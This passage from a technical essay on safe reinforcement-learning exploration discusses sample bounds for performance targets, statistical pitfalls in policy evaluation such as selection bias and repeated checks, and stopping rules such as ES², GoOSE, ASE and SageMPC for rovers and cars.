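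Li and Cheung's experiments are better evidence. They used two simulated chains of four positions each, in which the actions left and right moved the system in the intended direction 90% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. Episodes lasted eight steps, starting at the end of the chain in one case and one position from the end in the other. With δ = 0.001, Li and Cheung tested targets of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, all attainable, and ran each experiment 20 times.

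BEE-GPI needed significantly fewer episodes than BPI-UCRL at every target, even though BPI-UCRL was given the true gap between V* and the target, which no engineer would know. That advantage makes the result more convincing, but the tests covered only four positions, and none involved a target that was out of reach. The experiments took about 72 hours of computing in total, so BEE-GPI may be slow to run on larger problems.

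Newer algorithms might narrow the difference. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, point out that many problems need far fewer episodes than the worst case. Their algorithm, PIPS, computes the best policy for its current estimate of the machine, then draws other plausible models at random until it finds one in which that policy is not the best. It uses this model to choose where to explore next. PIPS adapts to the difficulty of the machine, which a worst-case guarantee does not require. Al Marjani and Proutiere (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*, note that an algorithm can achieve the best worst-case result by sampling states and actions uniformly at random. Li and Cheung did not compare BEE-GPI with PIPS.

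### When no policy is good enough

If the target is out of reach, the confidence term also depends on the size of the machine. Li and Cheung prove that any algorithm then needs at least on the order of

H · S · A · log(1/δ) / d²

episodes on the hardest problems, where d is now the amount by which the best policy falls short. Their upper bound for BEE-GPI has the same factor S · A · log(1/δ), multiplied by about H⁴ instead of H, along with some further terms.

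The proof uses a machine whose states form a branching tree. In each state, the system can move further down the tree or take a final action, which ends the descent and leads either to a state with a reward at every remaining step or to one with no reward. All final actions have the same chance of success, which is too low to meet the target. But any action the system has not tested enough could have a chance high enough to make the target attainable, so the system has to test every final action in every state and at every step.

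Of the two minimum bounds, the one for an unattainable target has a confidence term that is larger by a factor of S · A. On a grid of 400 squares with four possible moves, that factor is 1,600.

The worst target is one that exactly equals V*. Li and Cheung point out that Degenne and Koolen's work implies that any algorithm with the required guarantee then needs an infinite expected number of episodes, even on a machine with one state and one step. However long the system explores, its data will fit both a machine whose best policy performs slightly above the target and one whose best policy performs slightly below it, and these require opposite answers. Engineers are unlikely to choose a target of exactly V*, but an ambitious target may come close, and each tenfold reduction in the gap between the target and V* multiplies the number of episodes by about a hundred.

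One remedy is to set two targets. Jourdan and Réda describe a version of the single-state problem in which the system must answer yes if some setting reaches the higher target and no if none reaches the lower one. If the best setting falls between the two, either answer is acceptable. Engineers who want an average of 0.60 but would accept 0.55 would no longer need to determine whether the best policy reaches 0.60.

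### Adding a safety limit

Without an added safety limit, BEE-GPI's optimism would be dangerous on a real turbine, because it steers the system towards untried actions that might turn out well. Li and Cheung's bounds do not cover exploration with such a limit, but we can reasonably infer that V* would become the value of the best policy that stays inside the safely explorable area. The limit can therefore rule out a target that the machine could otherwise meet. On the turbine model, for example, a weak backup policy could keep the system away from the high fuel levels it needs for an average of 1.16.

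In the worst case, the system would have to test every action in every state it can safely reach before it could report that no safe policy meets the target. It would also have to keep extending the area it can certify as safe, since a good enough policy might need states just outside it. This amounts to full coverage, so engineers who set a target to avoid full coverage could end up with it anyway, unless a budget stops the search first.

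### Setting a budget

BEE-GPI has no limit on the number of phases, so the engineers have to set an overall budget themselves.

Operators could base the episode budget on the risk they are willing to take. If each episode has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing damage and they accept a total risk of 1%, the system can run 10,000 episodes. The verification formula then gives a rough idea of which targets are worth trying. With H = 10 and δ = 0.05, even if the system used all 10,000 episodes for verification, it could only confirm a policy that exceeds the target by about 0.17 or more. If the target is closer than that to the best achievable value, the system would probably use up the budget without a result.

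A good budget is hard to choose in advance because it depends on the unknown gap. Budgets also change, as in Jourdan and Réda's example of medical trials, which may end early when the evidence is clear or continue when new funding arrives. Their algorithm for single-state problems, APGAI, can give its best answer at any time, and its probability of error falls exponentially with the number of tests. While every setting's average is below the target, APGAI tests the setting with the weakest evidence that it misses the target. Once an average rises above the target, APGAI tests the setting with the strongest evidence that it meets the target.

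Jourdan and Réda cite a proof that, with K settings, there are some problems on which any method with a fixed budget of trials will need at least K times as many trials as the minimum for a method that can choose when to stop.

If the budget runs out before the target is met, the engineers should not conclude that the target is unattainable. Suppose the target is 6, and exploration ends with a lower bound of 5.4 on the current policy's value and an upper bound of 7.1 on V*. A policy that meets the target may or may not exist. The engineers can use the current policy, whose value is probably at least 5.4, or run more episodes. If the upper bound had fallen to 5.9, they could give up on the target with some confidence.

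## How can one tell that the target has really been met?

If the estimated reward that ends exploration is too high, the policy will fall short of μ0, and the engineers may not find out until the policy has run the machine for some time.

### Three ways to estimate the reward

The engineers can run the policy on the machine, simulate it in a model learned from the data, or estimate its performance by reweighting the recorded runs, which is called off-policy evaluation. These methods differ in risk to the machine, bias (the average error of the estimate) and variance (how widely estimates scatter from one data set to the next).

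| Method | Risk to the machine | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the policy | every run is another trial | none, if the engineers fix the number of runs beforehand | high, because runs are few |
| Simulate it in a learned model | none | depends on the model's errors | falls as the data grow |
| Reweight recorded runs | none | none, if the explorer could have taken every action that the policy takes | very high for long runs |

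According to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), robot researchers can usually run only 10 to 60 real trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene after each one. If a policy's true success rate is 80%, its measured rate over 50 trials will fall between about 69% and 91% in 19 cases out of 20.

A learned model can simulate any number of runs, but the model's errors affect all of them. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, studied how such errors affect value estimates for policies fixed in advance. Both bias and variance shrink with more data, and the random error is usually much larger than the bias. In real data from a mail-order firm deciding which customers should get a catalogue, the estimated profit per customer still had a standard deviation of 5% with about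 1.5 million transactions and 3% with 16 million.

Models that predict video of a robot at work can have a large bias, often in the policy's favour. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted success rates with those from a physics simulator, for four policies on three two-armed tasks. The baseline model often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. Its predictions followed the line

predicted rate = 0.919 · true rate + 0.087

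so a policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 18% of the time, and a target of 30% would let through a policy with a true rate of 23%. Further training cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) likewise reports that tasks were easier in both of the models it tested than on the real robot.

Such models are more useful for comparing policies than for checking whether one meets a performance target. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks. But a performance target is an absolute number. If a model overestimates every policy's score by ten points, the ranking is still correct, yet policies that fall less than ten points short will appear to meet the target.

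Basic off-policy evaluation needs no model of the machine. It weights each recorded run by the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the explorer would. It then averages the weighted rewards to estimate the new policy's performance. Suppose the explorer picked one of three actions at random for ten steps, and the new policy always picks one particular action in each state. A recorded run then counts only if all ten actions match, which happens on average once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, and its weight is 59,049. The estimate is right on average, but with 10,000 recorded runs there is an 84% chance that none matches and the estimate is zero.

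Hans and colleagues' explorer would make this worse because its backup policy takes over after each new action. Its data would therefore contain few runs like those of a policy that sweeps the turbine's fuel up and down.

Researchers are still working on reliable error bounds for these estimates. *PERRY* (2025) constructs confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data, and *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates artificial runs from an estimated model to see how much the result varies. The second paper describes high-confidence evaluation from recorded data as relatively underdeveloped. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead changes the learning step to find a policy that earns a high reward and is easy to evaluate.

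### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Mannor and colleagues' finding that bias is the smaller problem applies to a policy chosen without looking at the data. A learning algorithm selects a policy for doing well on the data, which favours policies whose performance is overestimated.

Suppose that 25 policies all truly earn 0.95, that the target is 1.00, and that each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best-looking policy will appear to earn about 1.05 on average, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 25 will appear to meet the target. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of policies K. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) gives it as roughly √(2 · log K) standard deviations for large K.

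Alexander Hans, first author of the 2008 paper on safe exploration, later measured this effect. *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control* (Hans, 2014) proposes that an autonomous system adopt a new policy only if the policy's estimated value reaches a required minimum. The obvious estimate is the average over all states of the value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state. Hans tested how well this average identifies good policies.

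In one test, an archer moves the aim around a 5 × 5 target and shoots. The chance of a hit is 50% in the middle and falls to 6% in the corners. Hans learned 25 policies, each from its own random exploration, picked the one with the highest estimated value, and repeated this 400 times. With 300 observations per policy, the chosen policies earned 0.43 per step on average, compared with 0.39 for a random choice. With 1,000 or 2,000 observations, picking the highest estimate led to poor policies.

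More data made the choice worse because exploration started in the middle and rarely reached the border. The border has 16 squares. If the archer shoots once from each, there is a 95% chance of at least one hit. A square with one shot and one hit has an observed success rate of 100%, so the learning algorithm sends the archer there. Such lucky hits were less common with 300 observations. With 2,000, the estimates for good and bad policies were in the same range, so no minimum performance target could have separated them.

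Hans's remedy is to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty in each state:

lower estimate = average over all states of [ V(s) − ξ · σ(s) ]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of state *s*, σ(s) is its standard deviation, and ξ sets the degree of caution. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value exceeds the lower estimate with a probability of about 98% when ξ = 2. With ξ = 3, the chosen archery policies earned 0.48 with 300 observations and did not get worse with more data. In another test, a canoeist earns more the closer the canoe stays to a waterfall. Picking a policy at random worked better in that test than picking the one with the highest estimated value, and choosing by the lower estimate again corrected the problem.

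A lower estimate accounts for limited data but not for an unsuitable type of model. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if a model cannot represent the true values, more data will only increase the algorithm's confidence in a wrong answer. For machines with continuous states, Hans therefore evaluates a policy with a different type of model from the one that produced it, or with different data. Decision trees gave useful estimates of the quality of policies learned by neural networks.

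Fresh data remove the selection bias, which is why Li and Cheung use only fresh runs in BEE-GPI's verification phase. If the engineers in the example with 25 policies rerun the policy they chose, with the same precision, the new estimate will be 0.95 on average. It still has a 16% chance of reaching 1.00 by luck. If the engineers require the 95% lower bound to reach 1.00, this chance falls to about 0.4%.

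Set-aside data give a fair test for only one decision. If the first candidate fails and the engineers test 24 others on the same recordings, they are again choosing the luckiest of 25.

### Twenty chances to stop by mistake

Engineers who check the target after every batch of trials also give luck many chances. Suppose that the policy misses the target and that each check has a 5% chance of passing it anyway. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false stop is

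1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Checks are nearly independent if each uses its own test runs, like the five test episodes for the simulated taxi. Usually, though, the engineers reuse all the earlier data. At the last of 20 equally spaced checks, only 5% of the data are new, so the result will probably be the same as at the previous check.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the error rates for repeated checks on growing data in trials that compare two equally effective treatments. An error here means an apparent difference in either direction. The table adds the rates for independent checks and two ways to bring the overall rate back to 5%.

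| Number of checks | False result, independent checks | False result, growing data | Level per check, Pocock | Level per check, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 2.94% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 1.58% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 1.06% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% | 0.75% | 0.25% |

With 1,000 checks on growing data the rate is 53%, and with unlimited checks a false result is certain.

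Pocock illustrates the correction with a lymphoma trial that had five planned analyses. At the last one, tumours had shrunk in 34% of patients on one drug combination and 53% on the other. This difference would have been significant in a single test at the 5% level, but it was not significant at the stricter 1.58% level, and Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

An equal split divides the failure probability δ by the number of checks. It is stricter than necessary when the checks reuse a growing dataset, but it works however the checks are related. Both corrections require the engineers to know the number of checks in advance. If they don't, they can allow a failure probability of δ/2 at the first check, δ/4 at the second, δ/8 at the third and so on, because these never add up to more than δ. Fu and colleagues' grasping robot has no such correction, although it may check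 its 95% bound up to 30 times.

### Bounds that allow any number of checks

With a confidence sequence, there is no need to plan checks. The sequence has one interval after each trial, and the probability that every interval contains the true value is at least 1 − δ. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed to have this probability of containing the true value only if the number of trials is fixed beforehand.

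Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula. If the results scatter no more widely than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the interval after *t* trials is

average ± 1.7 · √( (log log(2t) + 0.72 · log(10.4/δ)) / t )

With δ = 0.05, this is ±0.40 after 100 trials and ±0.13 after 1,000, compared with ±0.20 and ±0.06 for ordinary 95% intervals. Howard and colleagues also have a more elaborate version that stays within twice the ordinary width over a very wide range of sample sizes. With intervals twice as wide, the engineers need about four times as many trials for the same precision, but they can look at the results after every run, stop whenever they like, or carry on after a disappointing result.

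If a test with 50 planned runs narrowly fails, experimenters may be tempted to add ten more and test again. Snyder and colleagues call this p-hacking, because anyone who keeps adding runs until a test succeeds will eventually succeed by chance. Their test, STEP, allows extra runs. It compares a new policy with an existing one, so it suits a target based on the current controller's performance. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

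*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to several policies and makes good use of imperfect simulators. The method uses simulated results to decide how much of the error probability to give each comparison, which also affects which policy to run next on the real robot, but it draws conclusions only from the real runs. A poor simulator can therefore waste trials but cannot raise the error probability, provided that the engineers settle its role before the first real run. The method needed up to 50% fewer real runs than other statistically rigorous methods.

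### The average at the moment of stopping

Even when the decision to stop is sound, the average computed at that moment tends to be too high. Shin and colleagues give a simple example. If someone repeats an experiment until the first success and then calculates the success rate, the expected result is

μ · log(1/μ) / (1 − μ)

where μ is the true rate. A true rate of 50% gives 69% on average, and a true rate of 20% gives 40%. With a true rate of 50%, half of all experiments end after one attempt with a recorded rate of 100%. A quarter end after two attempts with a rate of 50%, and only the remaining quarter last long enough to record anything lower.

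A performance target has the same effect, usually to a smaller degree. Shin and colleagues cite a classical theorem that the average is biased upwards whenever an experiment ends because its average has crossed a preset boundary. The experiment continues after an unlucky streak, so later results dilute that streak, but a lucky streak ends the experiment before this can happen.

Exploration can also bias averages downwards. Many algorithms try an action more often if it has done well so far. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that an action with a lucky start gets more trials, which bring its average back towards its true value, while one with an unlucky start gets few further trials and keeps its low average. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) calculates the size of this bias for standard algorithms.

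The downward bias is not reassuring, because it applies to a given action at a given time. Engineers look at the action or policy that did best, at a time when the results were good, and both choices push the average up. Shin and colleagues show that the net bias can be upward or downward, and they prove that it is upward for the action chosen by one well-known algorithm for finding the best option.

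A valid confidence sequence for the policy still holds when the engineers stop, so they can rely on its lower limit. If they also want an unbiased average, for example to predict the turbine's output, they need to do a fixed number of new runs and average only those.

### A bound that adapts to the problem

Worst-case formulas for the number of trials are often far too pessimistic. Khamaru, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning*, compute an error bound from the data and stop when it is small enough. Their procedure, EmpIRE, evaluates a fixed policy on a machine with finitely many states. The engineers choose an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, and the program works in rounds:

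1. It collects more data, so that the total roughly doubles from one round to the next.
2. It uses most of the data to estimate the policy's value in every state. It keeps two small sets apart to estimate how far an error in one state spreads to the others.
3. It calculates an error bound from the noise observed in the data. In round *m*, the permitted failure probability is proportional to δ/2ᵐ.
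4. If the bound is below ε, it stops. Otherwise it begins the next round.

Doubling the data each round keeps the number of checks small, since ten rounds increase the data roughly a thousandfold. By then, the program has divided the failure probability by about 1,000, but this changes the bound only slightly because the bound depends mainly on the logarithm of that probability.

The final estimate is within ε of the true value in every state with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Khamaru and colleagues prove that EmpIRE needs no more data than a procedure with access to its true error, up to constant and logarithmic factors. In simulations of a two-state process, EmpIRE used up to about 1,000 times less data than the worst-case formula requires. The true error was still well below the calculated bound, so EmpIRE could probably have stopped earlier.

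For a performance target, the engineers could replace the test in step 4 and stop when the estimate minus the error bound reaches the target. This would be valid because the bound holds in all rounds at once. For example, an estimate of 6.4 with a bound of 0.3 meets a target of 6. But the guarantee covers one fixed policy, so it would no longer apply if the algorithm kept revising the policy on the same data.

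EmpIRE is hard to use on a real machine and better suited to a simulator. Each sample consists of one transition from every state, including dangerous ones, so a safe explorer cannot collect one. The first round also requires many samples, and the number depends on the discount factor γ, the weight of a reward relative to one received a step earlier. The round needs more than 6,400 samples for γ = 0.9 and more than 640,000 for γ = 0.99.

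### Running a policy that has never run before

Testing the policy on the real machine gives the most trustworthy estimate of its reward, but Hans warns that an inadequate policy could damage the system during the test. Exploration may have tried every action that the policy takes, but never in that order.

Estimates from learned models and value functions can reduce the number of risky tests. These estimates tend to be too high, so a policy that misses the target even in them is probably not worth running, while one that meets it still needs a real test.

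During that test, the safety function or the pessimistic safe set should remain in force, with the backup policy ready to take over. The test then measures the reward that the candidate and its safety system earn together. If the engineers later remove the safety system to gain a little more power, they will be running a setup they have never tested. If the backup policy intervenes often, the candidate and its safety system may miss a target that the candidate would meet alone.

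Recorded data can also lack the accident that matters. One of Hans's tests uses a maze with a trap, where moves sometimes go sideways. If the agent never slipped into the trap from the neighbouring square during exploration, the learned policy took a short cut past it. With 1,000 or 2,000 observations, even selecting by the lower estimate with ξ = 3 tended to give poor policies. A larger ξ would have helped here, but with fewer observations the uncertainty could then outweigh the estimated reward.

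Verification runs are unlikely to reveal a rare accident. After 300 runs without damage, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of damage per run is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million runs without damage, and each run would itself risk damage. A few hundred runs may be enough to confirm that a policy meets its reward target, but the evidence that it is safe has to come mainly from the safety limits and the assumptions behind them.

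## Can exploration stop once no unexplored area could improve the result?

Exploration can stop once no uncertified area could improve on the best policy in the area already certified as safe. This rule falls between full coverage and a performance target. The engineers do not have to choose μ0, and under the right assumptions the final policy is close to the best safe one.

Wachi and Sui built such a rule into their algorithm SNO-MDP, which has two stages. In the first, the system expands its pessimistic safe set as SafeMDP does. In the second, it stays inside that set and looks for the policy with the highest reward. The set is fixed by then, so the program no longer has to allow for uncertainty about safety. Without an early stop, the first stage lasts until the intervals at all the expanders are narrow, and the system may collect little reward until then.

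### The ES² test

Wachi and Sui call their test Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety, or ES². The reward in each state is unknown at the start, like the safety measure, so the program fits a second Gaussian process to the reward readings and computes a lower and an upper bound for every state. After each round of the first stage, the test runs as follows:

1. The program draws up an imaginary world that contains every state in the optimistic safe set, as if the system could enter all of them.
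2. It gives each state in the pessimistic safe set its lowest plausible reward.
3. It gives every other state in this world its highest plausible reward.
4. It computes the best plan for the imaginary world, which sets one action for each state.
5. It checks where this plan leads in a single step from every state in the pessimistic set. If all these steps stay inside the set, the first stage ends. Otherwise the system explores for another round.

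Checking a single step is enough because the check covers every certified state, and any plan that leaves those states must do so by a single step from one of them.

The assumed rewards make leaving the explored area look as good as the data allow. If the best plan under these rewards still stays inside, leaving could improve the result only because the rewards inside remain uncertain.

### An area worth 75 and an area worth 100

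With a discount factor γ, a reward of r at every step forever is worth r/(1 − γ), which is 100r for γ = 0.99. Suppose a rover can earn at least 0.8 per step on a certified square, which is worth 80. It can ignore an uncertified area where it could earn at most 0.75 per step, because that area is worth at most 75. If the upper bound is 1.0 per step, the area could be worth 100, so the rover keeps exploring.

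Further readings can rule out unexplored areas by lowering the upper bound outside, for example from 1.0 to 0.78, or by raising the lower bound inside. If the certified square actually yields 0.9 per step, more reward readings there could raise its lower bound from 0.8 to 0.88 without the rover going anywhere new. The rover could then ignore any area with an upper bound of at most 0.88 per step.

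Distance also matters, because exploration stops only if the best plan from every certified square, including those at the edge, stays inside the certified area. Suppose an edge square is next to the uncertified area worth 75, and each step from it towards the good square earns only 0.2. If the good square is eight steps away, walking to it is worth 75.4, so the best plan stays inside. If it is nine steps away, walking to it is worth 74.8, so the best plan enters the uncertified area and exploration continues.

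A lower discount factor makes this test stricter. With γ = 0.9, the good square is worth 8 and the outside area 7.5. If a step earns 0.2, going back to the good square from one step away is worth 7.4. The test therefore fails if any edge square is one step from the good square. Engineers who choose a low discount factor to make planning easier may lengthen the first stage as a result.

### How close to the best safe policy?

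Wachi and Sui prove that SNO-MDP with ES² keeps its near-optimality guarantee. With high probability, at all but t̃ time steps, the policy's value falls short of the best safe policy's by at most

V_max · (δ + Σ / R_max), where Σ = ½ · √(C · α · Γ / t̃)

Here t̃ is the first time the test succeeds, R_max is the largest possible reward per step, and V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total. δ is the failure probability of the safety bounds. C, α and Γ are the reward counterparts of the noise constant, caution factor and information quantity that SafeMDP's theorem uses for the safety measure.

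If R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and Σ = 0.1, the permitted loss is 100 × 0.15 = 15 out of a possible total of 100. Stopping sooner weakens the guarantee because Σ is roughly proportional to 1/√t̃. If the test succeeded in a quarter of the time, Σ would double to 0.2 (ignoring the slow growth of α and Γ) and the permitted loss would rise to 25.

The second stage also restricts the system to those certified states that the plan from step 4 leads to, which can reduce its total reward. Suppose one certified square reliably earns 0.5, while another, at a dead end, really earns 0.9 but has so few readings that its reward could be anything from 0 to 1. The plan is computed with a reward of 0 at the dead end, so it leads to the first square. The rover therefore never visits the dead end and loses 0.4 per step, or 40 in total. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof treats Σ as a limit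 on the reward uncertainty in every state. Here Σ would have to be at least 0.5, and the permitted loss at least 50. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the system has also learned a good deal about the rewards inside the safe area.

### P-ES²

ES² treats a state that is probably unsafe in the same way as one that is almost certainly safe, as long as both are in the optimistic set. The proof needs this, but it can keep the system exploring for the sake of areas it will never be able to enter. Wachi and Sui therefore offer a more practical variant, P-ES², which weights each state by the probability *p* that it is safe:

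V(s) = max over s′ of p(s′) · [ r′(s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

The reward r′ is the same as in steps 2 and 3. With the remaining probability 1 − p, the imaginary system enters a state where it never receives any reward.

The weighting is much harsher than it looks. Suppose that the outside area could earn 1.0 per step and has a 90% chance of being safe. If the program applied this chance once, the area would be worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, more than the 80 available inside. But the formula applies it at every step, so staying there forever is worth only

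0.9 / (1 − 0.9 · 0.99) ≈ 8.3

By the same formula, a certified square with a reward of 0.8 and a 99.9% probability of being safe has a value of about 72.7. P-ES² would stop exploring here, while ES² would continue.

On a real map, whether a square is safe does not change between visits, so the formula counts the same uncertainty each time the rover visits the square. P-ES² has no near-optimality guarantee, and this example shows how it can give up a promising area. Using P-ES² does not make the system less safe, because the rover stays inside the pessimistic set under either test.

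### Reward saved by stopping early

Wachi and Sui first tested SNO-MDP on a 20 × 20 grid with random rewards and safety values, using γ = 0.99. At each step, the agent could read the values of its own square and the neighbouring ones. After switching to its second stage, SNO-MDP with ES² earned as much reward per step as an agent that knew the whole grid from the start. P-ES² reached high rewards sooner than ES². An older method, SafeExpOpt-MDP, seeks reward while expanding its safe area, and it sometimes got stuck at a mediocre spot because it had not expanded that area far enough.

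The second experiment used a height map of Mars with 40 × 30 squares, smooth random rewards and γ = 0.9. Slopes steeper than 25° were unsafe. The table shows the reward each method collected over the run, as a share of what a rover with full knowledge would collect.

| Method | Share of the ideal reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
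| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action in either experiment. ES² collected 59% more reward than the same algorithm without early stopping. The earlier stop may not explain the whole gain, because ES², unlike the other version, also limits the system in the second stage to the states that its plan leads to. The figures include the reward lost during exploration, so much of the gain probably comes from starting the second stage sooner. The gap would probably shrink in a much longer run, because the first stage would matter less.

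### A worse result on another map

Murali and colleagues obtained a much less favourable result for ES². They compared SNO-MDP with ES² to their own algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, which has no early stopping test and explores until every interval in its pessimistic set is narrow enough. On a Martian map of 40 × 40 squares, where slopes above 29° were unsafe, CoLSAFE-MDP's learned policy earned a mean reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for SNO-MDP with ES².

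These results don't establish that ES² stopped too soon and missed the best part of the map, because the two methods also use different estimators and choose their expanders differently. Murali and colleagues had to change SNO-MDP's settings to reproduce its earlier results, and in their version the safety intervals extend about 2.0 standard deviations either side of the estimate, compared with 1.4 in the original. Wider intervals make it harder to certify new squares as safe, whatever the stopping rule.

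During exploration, both methods earned about the same reward, 0.561 for CoLSAFE-MDP and 0.556 for SNO-MDP. CoLSAFE-MDP then improved greatly, whereas SNO-MDP gained only 0.011. Either SNO-MDP's certified area contained nothing better, or the second stage failed to find it, perhaps because ES² had confined the system to too few states. The reported numbers of certified states don't show which explanation is right, because CoLSAFE-MDP's number is larger than the number of squares on the map.

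On a random 20 × 20 grid, the methods found similar best rewards, but CoLSAFE-MDP needed more steps. On the Martian map, however, its exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP. To measure the stopping rule's effect, researchers would have to run CoLSAFE-MDP with and without ES² on the same maps.

### Certifying only what the task needs

ES² can end exploration early, but until it does, the system expands its safe area in every direction and may spend much of its effort on areas irrelevant to the task. Goal-directed exploration instead chooses which states to certify based on the system's goal.

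In 2019, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, presented GoOSE, an add-on that makes an existing learning algorithm safe. The existing algorithm needs no notion of safety. It works with GoOSE as follows:

1. The existing algorithm picks the state it would most like to visit from the optimistic safe set.
2. If that state is already in the pessimistic safe set, the system goes there.
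3. Otherwise GoOSE ranks the uncertified states by how useful they would be for reaching the chosen one. A state on a short possible route ranks high.
4. GoOSE looks for the highest-ranked state that a reading inside the pessimistic set might certify. Among the places where such a reading is possible, the system measures the one with the widest interval.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until GoOSE has either certified the chosen state or ruled it out. If it has ruled the state out, the existing algorithm picks another.

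Suppose a rover has to reach a rock ten squares to the east. SafeMDP might send it to the western edge of the safe area because the interval there is slightly wider. GoOSE sends it to the eastern edge and tries other directions only if the way east is blocked. GoOSE stops exploring for safety when the existing algorithm no longer selects uncertified states, so it needs no separate stopping rule.

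GoOSE also saves rounds when a single reading can certify a whole chain of states, each of which guarantees the safety of the next. SafeMDP adds one state per round, so a chain of 50 states takes 49 rounds, while GoOSE adds the whole chain at once.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE never needs more readings than the worst case for exploring the whole safe area, however it ranks the states. If it ranks them all equally, it explores like SafeMDP, so a poor ranking can lose the potential reduction in readings.

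They tested GoOSE on the problem of finding a safe path between two points. On 800 artificial maps, it needed 2.5 times fewer readings than SafeMDP. They then used maps from 16 places on Mars, each 100 to 150 squares wide, with four pairs of start and goal points per map. The table gives the results for GoOSE and SafeExpOpt-MDP relative to SafeMDP.

| Measure | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
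| Readings before the first safe path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route travelled while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per round | 37.8% | 518% |

SafeExpOpt-MDP travelled far less than GoOSE because it is designed to keep its route short, while GoOSE is designed to take few readings. But SafeExpOpt-MDP may never find a path even if one exists. For a rover whose wheels wear out, the distance travelled could matter more than the number of readings, and Turchetta and colleagues suggest ranking distant squares lower in that case.

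The first row compares when each method found its first path. SafeMDP may have found one well before it finished exploring, so GoOSE probably saves more than 70% compared with full coverage.

### Practising on a lower rope

When it searches a map, GoOSE assumes that every action has a single, known outcome. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) extends goal-directed exploration to machines whose actions have unknown, random outcomes. The paper compares its approach to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The steps are the same on both ropes, so practice on the low rope provides evidence about the high one.

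Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), needs a list of such analogies in advance. For any two state–action pairs, the list gives a limit on how much their outcome probabilities can differ. The engineers must also specify the smallest probability that any possible outcome can have, because overlooking a single outcome could be fatal. If that minimum is 10%, for example, a possible outcome has less than a 1% chance of remaining unseen in 44 attempts.

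ASE computes the plan that would collect the most reward if outcome probabilities were as favourable as the data allow. It follows the plan if every state and action the plan could involve is in the certified set. Otherwise, it tries certified actions that resemble the uncertified steps of the plan or of the way back. It does not try to certify actions that the plan would never use.

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE on a grid of islands surrounded by danger and on a simple platform game. Before settling on a good policy, ASE took far fewer poor actions than a version that expanded the certified set in all directions. Neither version reached a dangerous state. The table shows how often, on average, three methods without safety limits reached one.

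| Method without safety limits | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE, which explores towards the goal | 85 | 83 |
| Occasional random actions | 915 | 768 |
| R-Max, which explores everything | 5,016 | 542 |

On the islands, exploring towards the goal led to 98% fewer dangerous states than exploring everything. This is good evidence that a narrower search reduces risk by itself, although 85 accidents would still be far too many for a real machine.

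The theorem for ASE guarantees safety and a limited number of poor actions, but the limit does not reflect how much exploration ASE avoids by exploring towards the goal. If the best safe policy uses almost every safe state, ASE has to certify almost all of them.

### Two goals for a car

Unlike a simulated rover that moves from square to square, a car has a speed and a turning circle, and it may detect an obstacle too late to stop. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), covers such machines when engineers know how the machine responds to its controls but not where the obstacles are.

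Their algorithm, SageMPC, compares two goals. The optimistic goal is the best resting point that the car might be able to reach safely, and the pessimistic goal is the best one that it can certainly reach safely. Exploration ends when the pessimistic goal is at least as good as the optimistic one. Suppose the car should stop as close as possible to a marker that, unknown to the program, lies inside an obstacle. If the pessimistic goal is 4 metres from the marker and the optimistic goal is 2.5 metres away, the car keeps exploring. Once its readings have ruled out every point closer than 4 metres, it drives to the pessimistic goal and stops.

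The two goals can coincide after a finite number of readings because the optimistic test includes a margin. A point passes only if the upper bound on its safety measure exceeds the threshold by at least ε. Once the gap between the upper and lower bounds is smaller than ε, any point that passes also has a lower bound above the threshold, so it is certified safe.

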